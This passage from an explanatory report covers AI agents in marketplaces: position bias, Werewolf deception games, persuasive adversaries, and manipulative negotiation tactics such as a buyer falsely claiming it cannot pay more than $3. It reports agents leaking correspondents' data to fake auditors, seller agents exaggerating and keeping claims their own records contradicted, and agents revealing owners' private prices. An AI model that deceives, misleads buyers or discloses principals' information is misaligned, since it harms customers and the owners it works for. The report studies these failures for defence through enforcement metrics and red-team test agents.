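It is less clear how much this bias harms customers. A related test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a list used three identical businesses. If the offers also came from identical businesses, taking the first did no harm and saved time. But another experiment suggests that the bias can harm customers. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit (what their purchases were worth to them, minus the price) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that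 longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers.

A dishonest seller could exploit the bias by replying fastest. The buyer's software can prevent this by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them to the model together, in random order.

### Deception games and persuasive adversaries

Reid and colleagues support their advice to distrust strangers with figures from two other studies. In the first, *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), AI agents played 100 games of Werewolf, a party game in which two hidden werewolves try to eliminate six other players before those players vote them out. The werewolves won 70 games, the other players won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. Reid and colleagues note that the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

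The players also judged whether each statement was deceptive, and were right 52% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the correct answer was whatever the speaker had privately reported. Speakers labelled about 70% of their statements deceptive, including 107 of the 150 made by ordinary villagers, so a player who called every statement a lie would have scored better than 52%. The paper also doesn't name the model it tested. The Doctor, an honest role, attracted more suspicion on average (60.8%) than the werewolves (53.3%). This result is more useful for a marketplace because it suggests that an agent that has to pick out dishonest sellers may avoid honest ones instead.

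The second study, *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026), put one persuasive adversary into a group of agents debating a question. It reports that the adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Reid and colleagues give the fall as 10 to 40 percentage points, which is a larger effect. A group that is normally right 80% of the time would be right 48% of the time after a 40% fall, but only 40% of the time after a 40-point fall. More agents or more rounds of debate did not reliably help. Letting agents look up documents sometimes made matters worse, because it made bad arguments seem more credible.

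A buyer gains little by asking several agents about a seller if the seller may control some of them. Microsoft Research tested this on its platform with three fake accounts that posed as auditors and named one another as references. Many agents complied with their requests. One listed five of its real correspondents, summarized the conversations and gave the times of the messages. Checking a claim helps only if the agent chooses the source itself, for example by looking up a company's number in an official register instead of following a link from the seller.

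### Whether newer models do better

Newer models are better at resisting familiar tricks, but can still fall for strange ones. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) used a model to turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 negotiating tactics. They tested the tactics in a simple market where each coffee bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer. In one tactic, the buyer claimed its payment algorithm was mathematically unable to pay more than $3 a bean.

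When GPT-5.1 played both sides without these tactics, all 1,000 negotiations ended in a deal that benefited both. Against a buyer that used the tactics, the seller sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations when it ran on GPT-5.1, 0.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 17.1% on the small model Qwen3-4B. Huang and colleagues say forthcoming work finds a similar pattern in GPT-5.4. The low rates are averages over many tactics, and a fraudster would reuse whichever ones worked. One line of ordinary code that rejected any price below $4 would have prevented all of these losses.

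A price floor prevents losses but doesn't secure a good price. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a fairly small model trained to bargain acted as the buyer against a seller run by GPT-5.4. It scored 0.41 on a scale of how much of the available gain the buyer won, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. A possible reason, according to *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is that training a model to be helpful may also lead it to reveal its owner's private information or concede at the first resistance. Hard bargaining breaks no safety norm, but owners can reduce its cost by not telling the agent the highest price they would pay until it needs to know.

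Sellers' agents may also mislead buyers without being told to. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents running on five models repeatedly rewrote the descriptions of tools they were selling, and buyers' agents chose from the descriptions alone. The prompt mentioned neither competitors nor honesty. How far the claims went beyond the sellers' own evidence varied about tenfold between models. Four of the five exaggerated only mildly, but none removed claims that its own records contradicted. A buyer's agent should therefore try a tool on a small job before paying for a large one.

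### Five measures of enforcement

To judge whether enforcement works, a marketplace needs to know how much activity its rules cover, how many harmful sessions get through, how many honest visitors it excludes, how quickly it can revoke access, and how much harm it moves elsewhere. Counting blocked agents doesn't show whether the marketplace is safer.

In a hypothetical month, a marketplace handles 1,000,000 agent sessions. Of these, 700,000 come from participants in its protocol, and 0.1%, or 700, are harmful. The other 300,000 come from agents outside the protocol, and 3%, or 9,000, are harmful. A filter stops 80% of the outside agents' harmful sessions, so 1,800 get through. It also stops 5% of their 291,000 harmless sessions, resulting in 14,550 false exclusions. In total, 2,500 harmful sessions get through, and a $50 cap on losses per session limits total losses to $125,000.

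**Coverage.** The protocol covers 70% of sessions but only 700 of the 9,700 harmful ones, or 7%. A marketplace should therefore report the share of harmful sessions covered as well as the share of all sessions. It can count participants directly, but has to estimate the number of undeclared agents from its detector's results and error rates.

Complaints alone undercount the harmful sessions that get through, because many victims don't notice the harm or don't bother to complain. Comparing two separate lists gives a better estimate. Suppose buyers complain about 600 harmful sessions, payment disputes reveal 500, and 120 are on both lists. Buyers then complained about 120 of the 500 disputed sessions, or 24%. If they complained about the same share of all harmful sessions, the total is 600 / 0.24, or 2,500. The true total is higher if obvious frauds tend to appear on both lists.

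Appeals also undercount false exclusions, since most people go to another shop instead. The marketplace can get a better estimate by admitting a random 1% of the sessions its filter would have stopped and observing what happens. In the invented month, that is about 218 sessions, of which roughly 146 would prove harmless. The other 72 could cost up to $3,600 under the cap, a modest amount for a reliable estimate.

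The marketplace can measure how long revocation takes by revoking a test agent's credential and having the agent try it at every connected site every ten minutes. If the marketplace revokes the credential at noon and the last site stops accepting it at six, revocation took six hours. The slowest site matters most, because a fraudster will go there. Credentials that expire quickly limit the delay, but Reid and colleagues note that they work poorly for long-running agents.

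Delays can also arise in an owner's own systems. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent agrees to a price above $10,000 because it checked its limit only at the start. Checking again just before buying would have prevented this.

**Harm that moves elsewhere** is the hardest to measure, because the evidence is on other companies' systems. Suppose that after the filter starts, harmful sessions rise from 4,000 to 6,500 a month at a neighbouring marketplace, and from 4,000 to 4,500 at similar but unconnected marketplaces. The general increase explains 500 of the neighbour's extra 2,500 sessions, so the filter probably displaced the other 2,000. The 7,200 harmful sessions it stopped would then be a net reduction of only about 5,200. Card networks are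 well placed to make this comparison because they see disputes from many shops.

### Sending in test agents

A marketplace can test its filter by sending in agents that break its rules on purpose. If the filter stops 320 of 400 test agents, its estimated catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. At that rate, between about 1,440 and 2,160 of the 9,000 harmful sessions would get through. The marketplace can measure false exclusions in the same way by sending in harmless agents.

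The staff who run the filter shouldn't know when the tests will happen, or they may watch more closely that week. The test agents should use varied software and network addresses. They should deal only with buyers and sellers that the testers control, so that no customer loses money.

These tests cover only the tricks the testers include. Huang and colleagues found that asking a model directly for negotiating tactics produced conventional ones, so they started from encyclopedia articles instead. A marketplace could use the same method to come up with tactics for its test agents.

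### Which change helps most

To compare possible improvements, the marketplace has to assign a dollar cost to each false exclusion. The table uses an assumed cost of $3 and changes one thing at a time.

| Change (all numbers invented) | Harmful sessions that get through | False exclusions | Maximum loss | Loss plus cost of exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 14,550 | $125,000 | $168,650 |
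| Halve participants' harmful sessions | 2,150 | 14,550 | $107,500 | $151,150 |
| Bring half of the outsiders' harmless sessions into the protocol | 2,500 | 7,275 | $125,000 | $146,825 |
| Cut the filter's false exclusions from 5% to 2.5% | 2,500 | 7,275 | $125,000 | $146,825 |
| Raise the filter's catch rate from 80% to 90% | 1,600 | 14,550 | $80,000 | $123,650 |
| Lower outsiders' cap to $25 | 2,500 | 14,550 | $80,000 | $123,650 |
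| Lower everyone's cap to $25 | 2,500 | 14,550 | $62,500 | $106,150 |

Recruiting honest outsiders raises coverage from 70% to about 85% but does not change the number of harmful sessions that get through. It still has some value because it halves the number of false exclusions.

Lowering everyone's cap seems to help most, but the table leaves out the honest orders that a lower cap blocks. For outsiders, the lower cap saves $45,000 across the 276,450 harmless sessions that pass the filter, or about 16 cents per session. Extending it to participants saves another $17,500 across 699,300 harmless sessions, or 2.5 cents per session. If the lower cap costs the marketplace 10 cents in lost profit per harmless session, it is worthwhile for outsiders but not for participants.

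Raising the catch rate to 90% also saves $45,000 and doesn't turn away large orders, so it is the best single change unless the stricter filter stops more than about 8% of harmless sessions. Above that rate, lowering the outsiders' cap would be better.

The marketplace can't simply add the two savings together, because lowering the outsiders' cap saves less once the filter is in place. If the filter catches 90%, the lower cap saves only $22,500, or 8 cents per harmless session, which is less than the 10 cents it costs. The saving would be even smaller if some harmful sessions didn't reach the cap, or if fraudsters responded to a lower cap by opening more sessions.
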